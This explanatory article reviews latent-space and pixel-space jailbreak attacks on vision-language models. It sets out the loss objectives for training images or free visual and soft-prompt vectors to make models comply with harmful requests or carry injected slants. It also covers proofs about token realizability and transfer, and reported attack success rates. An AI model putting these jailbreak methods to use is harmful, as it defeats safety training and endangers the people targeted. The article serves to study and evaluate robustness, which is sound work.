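# Attacks that train visual tokens in the latent space of multimodal language models

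## How an image becomes input to a language model, and where an attacker can intervene

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Language models compute on vectors, so the system first turns the image into vectors. A vision encoder produces a set of features from the image, and a small network called the projector maps those features into the language model's input space. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, and they sit in the input beside the vectors for the user's words. An attacker who controls the visual tokens can strongly influence the answer. The usual attack, called a pixel-space attack, changes the image and lets the encoder and projector compute the tokens. A latent-space attack directly sets or trains vectors inside the model, here the visual tokens, without using an image.

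### One image, step by step

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient running example because it is open and simple, and researchers still test it three years after its release. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from the vision encoder of CLIP (a network trained on captioned pictures), a two-layer projector and the language model Vicuna, as described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

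The encoder takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels, cuts it into patches, and returns a feature vector of 1,024 numbers for each. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a study of how to discard surplus visual tokens, reports a 24 × 24 grid, which gives 576 vectors. Each vector also carries information from elsewhere in the image, so it corresponds only loosely to its patch. In the version *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector expands each vector to 5,120 numbers to match the width of the language model's word vectors. The model splits the user's text into tokens and looks up a vector for each in a fixed table. It then joins the image and text vectors end to end and writes its answer one token at a time, conditioning each on everything before it.

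In symbols, $x$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and projector together, $Z$ the visual tokens, $E(t)$ the embeddings of the text $t$, and $y$ the output:

$$Z = g(x), \qquad p(y \mid Z, E(t)) = \prod_{l} p(y_l \mid Z, E(t), y_{<l})$$

For LLaVA-1.5, $Z$ is a matrix with 576 rows. (Readers who go back to the original LLaVA paper, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), will find the letter $g$ standing for the encoder alone.)

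The language model can use these vectors because LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. The first uses captioned images to align the visual features with the space of word embeddings, and the second teaches the model to follow instructions about pictures. After that, the model gives visual tokens no special treatment. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, a later open model from Alibaba, as entering the context like the embedding of any other token. Latent-space attacks depend on the fact that the language model will compute on any vector in a visual token's place, whereas a word's vector has to be a row of the fixed table.

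Newer designs keep the same idea but arrange the parts differently. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. It also uses a scheme called DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate layers of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. $Z$ therefore enters at four places, and how much an attacker can do by writing to one of them may depend on which one it is. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the altered version through only some of the entries, and asked what colour the object was. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, altering the main input changed 65–74% of the answers, and altering the later entries changed none. In the original DeepStack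 model, altering the main input changed 5% of the answers, and altering the later entries changed 63%. The test covered only questions about colour and involved no attack, but the results suggest that training the input tokens alone would have more effect in Qwen3-VL than in DeepStack.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models still use a pretrained encoder, but that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch along with the language model, and that a few recent models have no encoder. In the encoder-free version built for comparison in the paper, $g$ is little more than a matrix multiplication on each patch.

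### Why an image acts as a soft prompt

Suppose an operator wants a language model to do a new task without retraining it. Writing instructions is one way. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, took another: they put a few extra vectors in front of the text and trained those. With the model's weights frozen, prompt tuning solves

$$\max_{P} \; \log p(y \mid [P; E(t)])$$

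where $P$ is a matrix of $k$ free vectors and $y$ the answer the operator wants. $P$ is a soft prompt. A written prompt has to choose among the words in the vocabulary, and the search for the best choice is discrete and clumsy. $P$ can take any value, so ordinary gradient descent works on it. An earlier method, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), had trained free vectors at every layer of the model, and Lester and colleagues showed that the input layer is enough.

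On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, soft prompts performed as well as tuning all the weights once the model reached 11 billion parameters. A prompt of five vectors for that model has only 20,480 numbers, and even a single vector gave strong results. When the researchers started training from the words for the possible answers, those words tended to remain the nearest neighbours of the trained vectors, but beyond that the researchers could not interpret the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) qualifies this with a small arithmetic experiment. A trained soft prompt made no sense when its researchers queried it alone, but the model could describe it, often exactly, when the query kept the context of the training.

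Visual tokens occupy the same kind of position as the learned vectors in prefix tuning. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) made this connection explicit by calling its method a form of image-conditional prefix tuning. Its early vision-language model, Frozen, kept a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained only an encoder, which turned each image into a "visual prefix" of two vectors. During training, the error signal flowed back through the language model to each prefix vector and then into the encoder. A latent-space attack uses the first half of this path, back through the language model to the visual vectors.

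The operator chooses the soft prompt in ordinary prompt tuning, but in a vision-language model it is chosen by whoever supplies the image, within the limits of what $g$ can produce. An image fills 576 positions in LLaVA-1.5, compared with the 100 vectors that Lester and colleagues used by default.

### Three places to intervene

Changing the **pixels** takes the least access at the moment of attack, since anyone who can get an image in front of the model can do it. Finding the right pixels takes more. If $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants, the problem is

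$$\min_{x'} \; -\log p(y^* \mid g(x'), E(t)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

No colour value may change by more than the budget $\varepsilon$, which keeps the new image close to the original. Solving this optimisation problem directly requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and gradients of the whole model. An attacker without it can solve the problem on another model and hope that the image also works on the target.

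**Encoder features** come one step later, between the encoder and the projector. An attacker can rarely modify them directly, and more often searches for pixels that push them towards a chosen target. This search requires only the encoder, and encoders tend to be public. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the public encoders CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular. However, a deployed model may use a different encoder. Qwen3-VL's encoder began as a public SigLIP-2 checkpoint and was then trained further, while Kimi K3's was not derived from a public encoder.

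Other feature attacks use the whole model. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) searched for pixel changes that push the internal representations in both the encoder and the language model away from those of the clean image. With budgets of only 0.002 to 0.005, they degraded the descriptions that Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 gave of 100 ImageNet pictures. Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions degraded the most and Gemma-3's the least. They counted any sufficiently different description as damage, which is much easier to achieve than a particular answer.

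Setting the **visual tokens** directly removes the image from the problem:

$$\min_{Z'} \; -\log p(y^* \mid Z', E(t))$$

This attack has no pixel budget and doesn't involve $g$, so the gradients have to pass only through the language model. The resulting $Z'$ may well be one that no image produces, since the tokens in the LLaVA-1.5 configuration above contain almost nine times as many numbers as the pixels. However, the attacker needs a way to write vectors into the language model's input. This isn't possible through an ordinary chat window, but some systems do transmit visual features. In the split inference that Du and colleagues mention, for example, one machine encodes the image and another runs the language model.

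### Who the attacker is

Two kinds of people might want to intervene in this process. One is the user, who wants an answer that developers trained the model to refuse to give. An input that makes the model comply anyway is called a jailbreak.

The other kind of attacker takes no part in the conversation. This attacker plants content on a web page, in an email or in a post, and waits for someone else's model to process it. An instruction hidden in such content that overrides the user's request is called a prompt injection. The user is the victim here, so the attack has to go unnoticed. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most jailbreak images would fail at this because they make the model produce text unrelated to the picture. The researchers trained images to make the model answer the user's question about the picture correctly, but with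 a slant the attacker chose, such as a political bias, a sentiment or a spam link. The attacker does not know the question in advance. In some cases the images worked where written instructions failed. LLaVA did not follow a written instruction to answer in Spanish or French, but it did so when given the trained image. The researchers guess that the image, working as a soft prompt, recovered abilities of the underlying language model that instruction tuning had suppressed.

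Zhang and colleagues also rule out soft prompts for this second attacker, arguing that an outsider cannot enter embeddings. That seems right for a system that accepts only images. It leaves latent-space attacks mainly to people who run the model themselves, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away instead. A token attack on one's own copy of a model is therefore better evidence of how strongly the tokens steer it than of any new danger to other people. The danger grows where a system accepts tokens from someone its operator does not trust, or where the attacker can convert trained tokens back into an image.

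### The pixel attack of 2023

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference for jailbreaking through pixels. The models it tested are old now, but later work on tokens uses its method.

Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences, $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and looked for an image that makes the model likely to produce them:

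$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid g(x'))$$

No user request appears in this formula; the attacker adds one only afterwards, beside the finished image. The search feeds in the current image, measures the loss, and sends the gradient back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. It nudges the pixels, clips any change that exceeds the budget, and starts again. By the chain rule the gradient has two factors:

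$$\nabla_{x'} L = J_g(x')^{\top} \, \nabla_Z L$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $J_g$ measures how the tokens change with small changes in the pixels. A token attack stops backpropagation at $\nabla_Z L$ and uses that gradient to update $Z$. Qi and colleagues described their own attack as "technically identical" to prompt tuning, but with harmful sentences instead of a useful task.

They ran it from a photograph of a panda with budgets of 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 colour levels, and from random noise with no budget. To test the images they wrote 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten outputs for each from the model MiniGPT-4, and judged by hand whether it had complied. The share of attempts that succeed by such a test is the attack success rate (in per cent):

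| Input beside the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice towards humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Trained image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Trained image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Trained image, no budget | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
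| Trained text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

With no attack (first row), MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests in two categories, so its guardrails there were already weak. The last column fluctuates as the budget grows, as one would expect with only a handful of instructions per category. Still, the gains are large, and they extend well beyond the training sentences, which contained no disinformation or advice on crime. An attack like this, where one trained input works across many different requests, is called a universal attack.

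The bottom row comes from a matching search over text. MiniGPT-4 turns an image into 32 visual tokens, so Qi and colleagues replaced them with 32 ordinary text tokens and minimized the same loss with a discrete search. This took roughly 12 times as much computation as the image attack and ended at a higher loss than even the tightest image budget. One reason may be that images offer far more possibilities to search. By their count, a 224 × 224 image has about $10^{362507}$ possible settings and a 32-token text has at most $10^{128}$. The other reason is that pixels, unlike words, allow small steps along a gradient. Qi and colleagues note that better discrete search might narrow the gap.

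Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a rate as an estimate that depends on the set of requests, the judge (a person, a word match or another model) and how the researchers combine repeated attempts. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model's safety stays the same. The paper deliberately excludes attacks that need the model's weights, which include most attacks on visual tokens, but the same problem applies to them.

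How successful an attack appears depends heavily on how success is measured. In their second test, Qi and colleagues paired the images with 1,225 text prompts known to draw toxic continuations and scored the outputs with an automatic classifier. MiniGPT-4 produced toxic text for 34.8% of the prompts with an ordinary image and for 67.2% with the best trained one. They used the same test to measure transfer, which is how well an attack works on a model it was not trained on. Images trained on MiniGPT-4 raised the figure for InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, from 34.2% to 57.5%. For a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had more safety training, they raised it only from 9.2% to 17.9%, while an image trained on that model itself raised it to 52.3%. The transfer figures somewhat overstate the attack's typical success, because the researchers reported the strongest of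 their four images for each pair of models.

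## What can be proved about tokens and pixels

An attacker who can write visual tokens can copy the tokens of any image, so a token attack is at least as strong as an image attack on the same model with the same goal. It is harder to say how much stronger it is, or whether a successful token attack means that some image would work too, but part of the answer can be proved mathematically.

### Every image attack is also a token attack

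Let $L(Z) = -\log p(y^* \mid Z, E(t))$ be the attacker's loss, and let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of images the system accepts. If the model receives $n$ visual tokens of $d$ numbers each, then

$$\inf_{Z \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} L(Z) \;\le\; \inf_{x \in \mathcal{X}} L(g(x))$$

where inf stands for the lowest value that the loss reaches or approaches. The right side searches only the realizable tokens, meaning those that some image produces. The left side searches every matrix of that size, including all the realizable ones, and searching a larger set can't give a higher minimum. Mathematicians call this kind of dropped constraint a relaxation. A pixel budget shrinks the set on the right still further, so it can only widen the gap.

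The argument holds for any test of success, not only the loss. If an image makes the model comply with a request, that image's tokens do too. The token attacker must control everything the image controls, which in Qwen3-VL includes the features that enter at later layers.

A model that withstands every token sequence therefore also withstands every image. The converse is false, as a toy example shows. Suppose an encoder takes one pixel $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs the token $(x, x)$, and the language model misbehaves only when the token lies within 0.5 of the point $(0, 1)$. An attacker who can set the token directly chooses $(0, 1)$ and succeeds. No image works, because the nearest token that an image can produce is $(0.5, 0.5)$, about 0.71 away.

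The safe direction of this inference would be very useful, but models rarely meet its premise. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tested several defences against attackers who train the vectors of a text prompt. Without restrictions, the attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence. To get a usable comparison, the researchers had to restrict the attacker to changing a fraction of each vector, for example 112 of the 3,584 numbers in Gemma 2 9B. Limiting how far the vectors could move would not have helped much, because the successful attacks had hardly changed the vectors' length or direction.

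There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that transformers of the usual design are almost always surjective, meaning that for any final-layer output there are input vectors that produce it. A layer in these models computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is a normalization step that rescales its input to a fixed size. Because the output of LN is bounded and $f$ is continuous, $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some length $M$. To get a chosen output $y$, the attacker needs an $x$ with

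$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right side maps the ball of radius $M + \|y\| + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required input. The same argument works for a sequence of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is also surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by getting GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which can't have been in its training data.

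The theorem doesn't quite cover attacks on visual tokens. It assumes the attacker can set every input vector, but a visual-token attacker can't change the user's text. It also covers only a single pass through the network, not ordinary generation, where the model feeds each new word back in through its fixed table. The theorem makes successful token attacks unsurprising, but it doesn't guarantee them or give a method for finding the input.

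### What a failed search proves

The inequality compares the best possible attacks. An experiment reports only the best attack that an optimizer found, which may be much worse. A token search can end at a higher loss than an image search on the same model, even though its true minimum is lower. So when a token attack fails, the model may be robust or the optimizer may be poor, and the attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

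*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reports stronger attacks on circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful answers. In the original evaluation, attacks on the input embeddings succeeded 15.7% of the time against a protected Mistral model and 9.6% against a protected Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the optimizer and starting the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. Both rates reached 100% when they also sampled a response every five steps of the attack, 20 per request, and counted a request as broken if any of those responses was harmful.

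Counting the best of 20 responses is the right test here, since the premise is that the model withstands *every* sequence and the 20 responses came from different stages of the search. In most comparisons, it would overstate the attack's success. The same attack reached 100% on three ordinary models, including Vicuna-7B v1.5, the starting point for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Schwinn and Geisler suggest using embedding attacks as a sanity check, because if a defence appears to stop unlimited ones, the evaluation is probably flawed.

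This problem has a longer history in image classifiers. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) re-evaluated seven defences, one of which appeared to keep 48% accuracy under attack. A repaired attack reduced that defence's accuracy to zero.

A weak optimizer can also make a model look safe against image attacks and vulnerable only to token attacks. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one pattern of pixels, confined to a narrow frame around the picture, to make a model output a different chosen text for each kind of image. With five targets on Qwen2.5-VL, a search directly over pixel values succeeded on none of the test images. The same search over normalized pixel values (shifted and rescaled, as the encoder receives them) succeeded on 66%, so working patterns existed that the first search failed to find. A token attack that succeeds where an image attack fails is therefore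 weak evidence that no image works.

Some defences use the relaxation to train a language model to resist continuous changes to its input vectors, in the hope that it will also resist written attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) found that this robustness carried over to three kinds of text attack in five models. *MixAT* (2025) reported less favourable results after running several attacks on each request and counting any success. Earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests, compared with less than 20% for a method that trains on both continuous and written attacks. Neither result contradicts the inequality, because its premise about every sequence never holds when training covers only the attacks that the optimizer finds.

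### Counting dimensions

How many token sequences can an image produce? For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 336 × 336 image has three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 values in all. The model turns it into 576 tokens, and *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) gives the width of its language model as 4,096, so the tokens contain 2,359,296 numbers. That is about seven times as many as the pixels. (The ratio of almost nine in the previous section belongs to the larger version, whose tokens have 5,120 numbers.)

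The encoder and projector are smooth enough that they map the 338,688-dimensional space of images to a set of measure zero in the 2,359,296-dimensional space of token sequences. If a token sequence is drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the probability that some image produces exactly that sequence is therefore zero.

The projector imposes a second limit. It maps each patch separately and receives 1,024 numbers for each, so every token lies on a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions inside a space of 4,096. An image can therefore produce almost none of the possible values of even a single token. This matters for attacks that train only a few tokens, because an image has enough pixel values to set 82 tokens freely. Some systems discard most tokens before the language model reads them, and the pruning method in *Don't Ask the LLM* keeps as few as 64 of the 576. With so few tokens,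 the pixel count excludes nothing, but the projector's limit still applies.

Qwen2.5-VL comes out differently. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and merges four neighbouring patches into each token. One token therefore stands for 28 × 28 pixels, or 2,352 colour values, whatever the size of the image. The token's width depends on the language model:

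| Model | Pixel values per token | Numbers per token | Are almost all token sequences unrealizable, by this count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 588 | 4,096 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,352 | 2,048 | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,352 | 3,584 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2,352 | 8,192 | Yes |

For a 336 × 336 image, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL has 144 tokens containing 294,912 numbers, fewer than the image's 338,688 pixel values. The 7B version's tokens contain 516,096 numbers, so pixels can't produce every possible token sequence. The count doesn't prove this for video, where the model groups two consecutive frames into each set of tokens. Each token then covers 4,704 pixel values, more than the 3,584 numbers it contains in the 7B version.

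High-resolution designs can instead lower the ratio of pixels to tokens. Liu and colleagues describe a version of LLaVA-1.5 that encodes a large image in tiles and then adds the tokens of a shrunken copy of the whole image. The copy adds tokens but no new pixels, so an even smaller part of the token space is realizable.

Having enough pixels doesn't guarantee that a token sequence is realizable. Pixel values are bounded, so the tokens they produce are bounded too, and a trained token can lie outside that region. The last step in Qwen2.5-VL is also a common type of two-layer network, which Jiang and Haghtalab prove is not almost always surjective. They mostly treat networks with equal input and output widths, so their result gives reason to doubt that this step is surjective in Qwen2.5-VL but doesn't prove that it isn't. For the 3B model, the pixel count therefore doesn't settle whether a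 trained token sequence is realizable.

A "yes" in the table doesn't rule out an image whose tokens are close enough to the trained ones to have the same effect, because comparing dimensions doesn't measure closeness. A crumpled sheet of paper fills almost none of the box it lies in, but it may still pass close to most points in the box. With 256 levels per colour value and 16 bits per token number, there are far more possible token sequences than digital images even in the 3B model. An exact match is therefore almost always impossible there too, but an attacker doesn't need one.

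### What a small pixel change can do to the tokens

For a small change $\delta$ to the pixels, calculus gives an approximation:

$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + J\delta$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at $x$, written $J_g$ in the previous section. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it has 2,359,296 rows and 338,688 columns. A small pixel change can move the tokens only along combinations of these columns, which span at most 14% of the token space's dimensions. For a token change in a random direction, the best pixel change could reproduce only about 38% of the intended length (the square root of 14%), leaving an error about 93% as long as the intended change.

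Some directions also require larger pixel changes than others. The singular values of $J$ measure how strongly it stretches different pixel changes. Moving the tokens a distance $c$ along a direction with singular value $\sigma$ takes a pixel change of size $c/\sigma$, so a direction with a tiny $\sigma$ may be out of reach under any reasonable limit on pixel changes. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, $J$ has more columns than rows, so every direction may be reachable in principle, but many could still require too large a pixel change.

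Fortunately for the attacker, an image attack doesn't have to imitate a particular token change. It only has to lower the loss:

$$L(g(x + \delta)) \approx L(g(x)) + (J^{\top} \nabla_Z L) \cdot \delta$$

With a budget of $\varepsilon$ per colour value, the best choice is to move each value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its entry in $J^{\top} \nabla_Z L$. The loss then falls by $\varepsilon \, \|J^{\top} \nabla_Z L\|_1$. This is the sum of contributions from all 338,688 values, so it can be large even if each contribution is tiny. If the gradient $\nabla_Z L$ is perpendicular to all the columns of $J$, the sum is zero, and small pixel changes have no first-order effect on the loss, even when a token attack works easily. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, depending on the model, the image and the target.

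Li and colleagues use the linear approximation in an unusual way. They want one pattern $\delta$ that works on many images, so they expand around the pattern and treat the image as the addition:

$$\phi(x + \delta) \approx \phi(\delta) + J_\delta\, x$$

Here $\phi$ is the vision encoder and $J_\delta$ its Jacobian at $\delta$. The term $\phi(\delta)$ is the same for every image and moves all of them to a distant region of the feature space. The term $J_\delta x$ depends on the image, so images of an intersection and a roundabout, for example, move in different directions from there. Li and colleagues checked this explanation by applying the pattern to an all-zero image. The resulting features were in the middle of those from the perturbed photographs, which formed a separate cluster for each category.

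To connect the features with the target text, they assume that each target text has a "proxy target embedding", a visual embedding $\hat{z}$ that makes the language model produce it. They are assuming, in effect, that a latent-space attack would succeed, which is a mild assumption given what unrestricted embedding attacks achieve. But it doesn't imply that an image can reach $\hat{z}$, which is the harder part.

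Their theorem addresses reachability for pairs of images. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a distance. Adding the same $\delta$ to two images leaves the difference between them unchanged, so

$$\|\phi(x_i + \delta) - \phi(x_j + \delta)\| \le K \, \|x_i - x_j\|$$

If the distance between the two proxy embeddings exceeds the right side of the inequality, no pattern can send both images to their targets. For instance, no pattern can send two nearly identical frames from a dashboard camera to very different targets. The proof is sound, but it applies only to fixed targets. Many embeddings may produce the same text, so an attacker can choose targets that lie close together. The theorem therefore shows that a given pair of embeddings can't be reached, but not that a given pair of outputs can't be produced.

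The linear step is the weakest part of the argument. Li and colleagues tested it by starting at the pattern $\delta$, adding a clean image at gradually increasing strength, and comparing the true features with the linear prediction until the attack's loss dropped sharply. At a strength of 1 on their scale, the relative error was 3% for InternVL3, 20% for LLaVA-1.5 and 49% for Qwen2.5-VL. By the time the loss dropped, at strengths of 50 for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and 200 for InternVL3, the error was between 76% and 91%. The predicted direction still agreed somewhat with the true one, with cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.72. Li and colleagues therefore call their analysis qualitative. An ordinary pixel attack avoids much of this error by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each.

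### Two networks that compute the same function

Everything so far concerns a single model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ask what happens when an attacker trains on one model and uses the result on another. Their proof uses a deliberately simple network, which turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and then takes a weighted sum:

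$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second network computes the same function in different internal coordinates. For some invertible matrix $Q$, its representation is $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $\tilde w = Q^{\top} w$. $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel in the product $\tilde w^{\top}\tilde\phi(x)$, so $\tilde f(x) = f(x)$ for every input.

A change to the input transfers perfectly, because two networks that agree on all inputs also agree on the altered ones. Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation. In the first network the output changes by $w \cdot \delta$. In the second it changes by

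$$\tilde w \cdot \delta = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

The attack has the same effect on both if and only if $w \cdot (Q\delta) = w \cdot \delta$. Gupta and colleagues treat this as equivalent to $w^{\top} Q = w^{\top}$, but that stronger condition is necessary only if *every* $\delta$ has to transfer.

An attack can also succeed without having exactly the same effect on both networks. If $Q$ doubles every vector, the condition fails, but the attack has twice the effect on the second network. The condition describes perfect transfer, and how much transfer to expect depends on which matrices $Q$ are likely.

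Gupta and colleagues work this out for a random rotation or reflection. Under a limit on the length of $\delta$, the best attack on the first network points along $w$. The fraction of its effect that survives in the second network is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. A random rotation sends $w$ in a uniformly random direction, and in a space of many dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular. $R$ has mean 0 and variance $1/H$, and its average absolute value is

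$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

The tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 numbers, which gives about 0.012. A typical attack would keep little more than 1% of its strength, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues also prove that

$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2\right)$$

so the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion. A heading in the paper has the size of the effect falling exponentially with the dimension, but that is true only of this tail probability. The average falls with the square root: four times as many dimensions halve it.

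Gupta and colleagues concede that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and that a fuller theory would have to include the effects of initialization and the order of the training data. They also acknowledge that their soft-prompt attacks were unstable, that they tested only models that join a separate encoder to a language model, and that their measures of similarity between models are heuristic. Related models may also differ by much less than a random rotation, and in Gupta and colleagues' experiments soft prompts transferred between fine-tuned copies of one model.

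Pixel changes transfer perfectly in the proof because it assumes two networks that agree on every possible image. Any two vision-language models in use will disagree on some images, and adversarial images are likely to be among them. Gupta and colleagues set out to explain why earlier studies had failed to transfer jailbreak images between such models. They argue that images act on the language model more like changes to its representations than like data. That may be a good description, but it doesn't follow from the proof, where pixels are the input and changes to them transfer perfectly.

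Trained tokens can transfer between models better than an adversarial image does. If two vision-language models have different encoders but the same unchanged language model, and read the same number of visual tokens, tokens trained on one will have exactly the same effect on the other, because they bypass the encoder. An adversarial image may fail on the second model because its encoder turns the image into different tokens. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't quite fit this case because its training also changes the language model's weights, so two versions with different encoders have similar but not identical language models.

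## White-box experiments that train the tokens directly

Researchers first trained free input vectors as an attack on text-only language models. Their results are relevant here because a language model processes visual tokens like any other input vectors.

### Free vectors beside a written request

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, placed 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after a harmful request and trained them to make the model begin its reply with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is". With $e$ for the embedded request, $P$ for the free vectors and $y^*$ for the target phrase, one step of the search is

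$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P L), \qquad L = -\log p(y^* \mid [e; P])$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in $P$ moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The researchers tried four other update rules and found the sign update the most stable. They set no limit on how far the vectors could move. They did not change the request's own vectors, because doing so risked overfitting and poor text.

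An individual attack trains new vectors for each request, while a universal attack trains one set by averaging the loss over many. Schwinn and colleagues ran both on 520 harmful requests and counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The table gives success rates in per cent for the two chat models, with the same requests for training and testing:

| Model and attack | What counts as a success | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
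|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, individual | The response when the target phrase first appears | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2, individual | Any response during the search | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2, universal | The response to the final vectors | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
| Llama 2, universal | Any response during the search | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Vicuna, individual | The response when the target phrase first appears | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
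| Vicuna, individual | Any response during the search | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| Vicuna, universal | The response to the final vectors | 85.4 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| Vicuna, universal | Any response during the search | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.7 |

One free vector was enough to make Vicuna, the starting point for LLaVA-1.5-7B, comply with most requests. Llama 2 was more resistant, but extra vectors helped the attack. The attack also succeeded more than 93% of the time on Mistral and Llama Guard, but those results are weaker evidence about safety training because the Mistral version was a base model not trained as a chat assistant, and Llama Guard is a classifier that screens conversations for unsafe content.

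The universal vectors also worked on new requests. After training on 130 requests, the final vectors succeeded on 67–90% of the other 390 with Llama 2, depending on the number of vectors, and on 84–86% with Vicuna. (Gupta and colleagues later trained 80 vectors in front of the request in much the same way, to study transfer.)

Schwinn and colleagues also compared the attack with fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful conversations, Llama 2 complied with 88.8% of the held-out requests. A universal attack reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, with much less memory. It also needed no harmful text to train on, only compliant openings. The comparison covers only one fine-tuning recipe, and the two methods' steps aren't equivalent, but it does show that the attack takes little compute. An individual attack took nine steps on average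 to get a compliant reply, which the researchers estimated was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over written text.

### Why repeated checks give higher rates

The rows for "any response" in the table use what Schwinn and colleagues call the cumulative success rate, the kind of count that Schwinn and Geisler later applied to circuit breakers. They ran each search for 200 steps and generated a response at every tenth. For $n$ requests with $m$ responses each, the rate is

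$$\mathrm{CU} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of } r_i^1, \dots, r_i^m \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

If each response had an independent 10% chance of success, twenty responses would give a cumulative rate of 88%. Responses from one search are far from independent, but extra attempts can still only raise the rate. The best of 20 checks also beats the final one because the search doesn't improve steadily. Universal vectors from the last step did worse than vectors from earlier steps in every setting.

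The cumulative rate is a good measure for an attacker with a private copy of the model, who can read all 20 responses and keep the one that works. An attacker who has to fix one set of vectors before knowing the request should expect a rate closer to the final one.

Counting a request as a success if any attempt succeeds also makes false successes more likely. If a word match wrongly counted 5% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors were independent, 64% of requests that drew only harmless responses in 20 tries would have at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that their test counts nonsense as a success if it contains no refusal phrase.

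The word match probably also produced the opposite error, counting successful attacks as refusals. With Mistral, every universal attack trained on the full set stopped at 97.7%. The paper lists 12 requests that kept failing, which make up the missing 2.3% of the 520. All 12 contain the letters "legal", as part of "illegal" or "legally", so the word match may well have classified a repetition of the request as a refusal.

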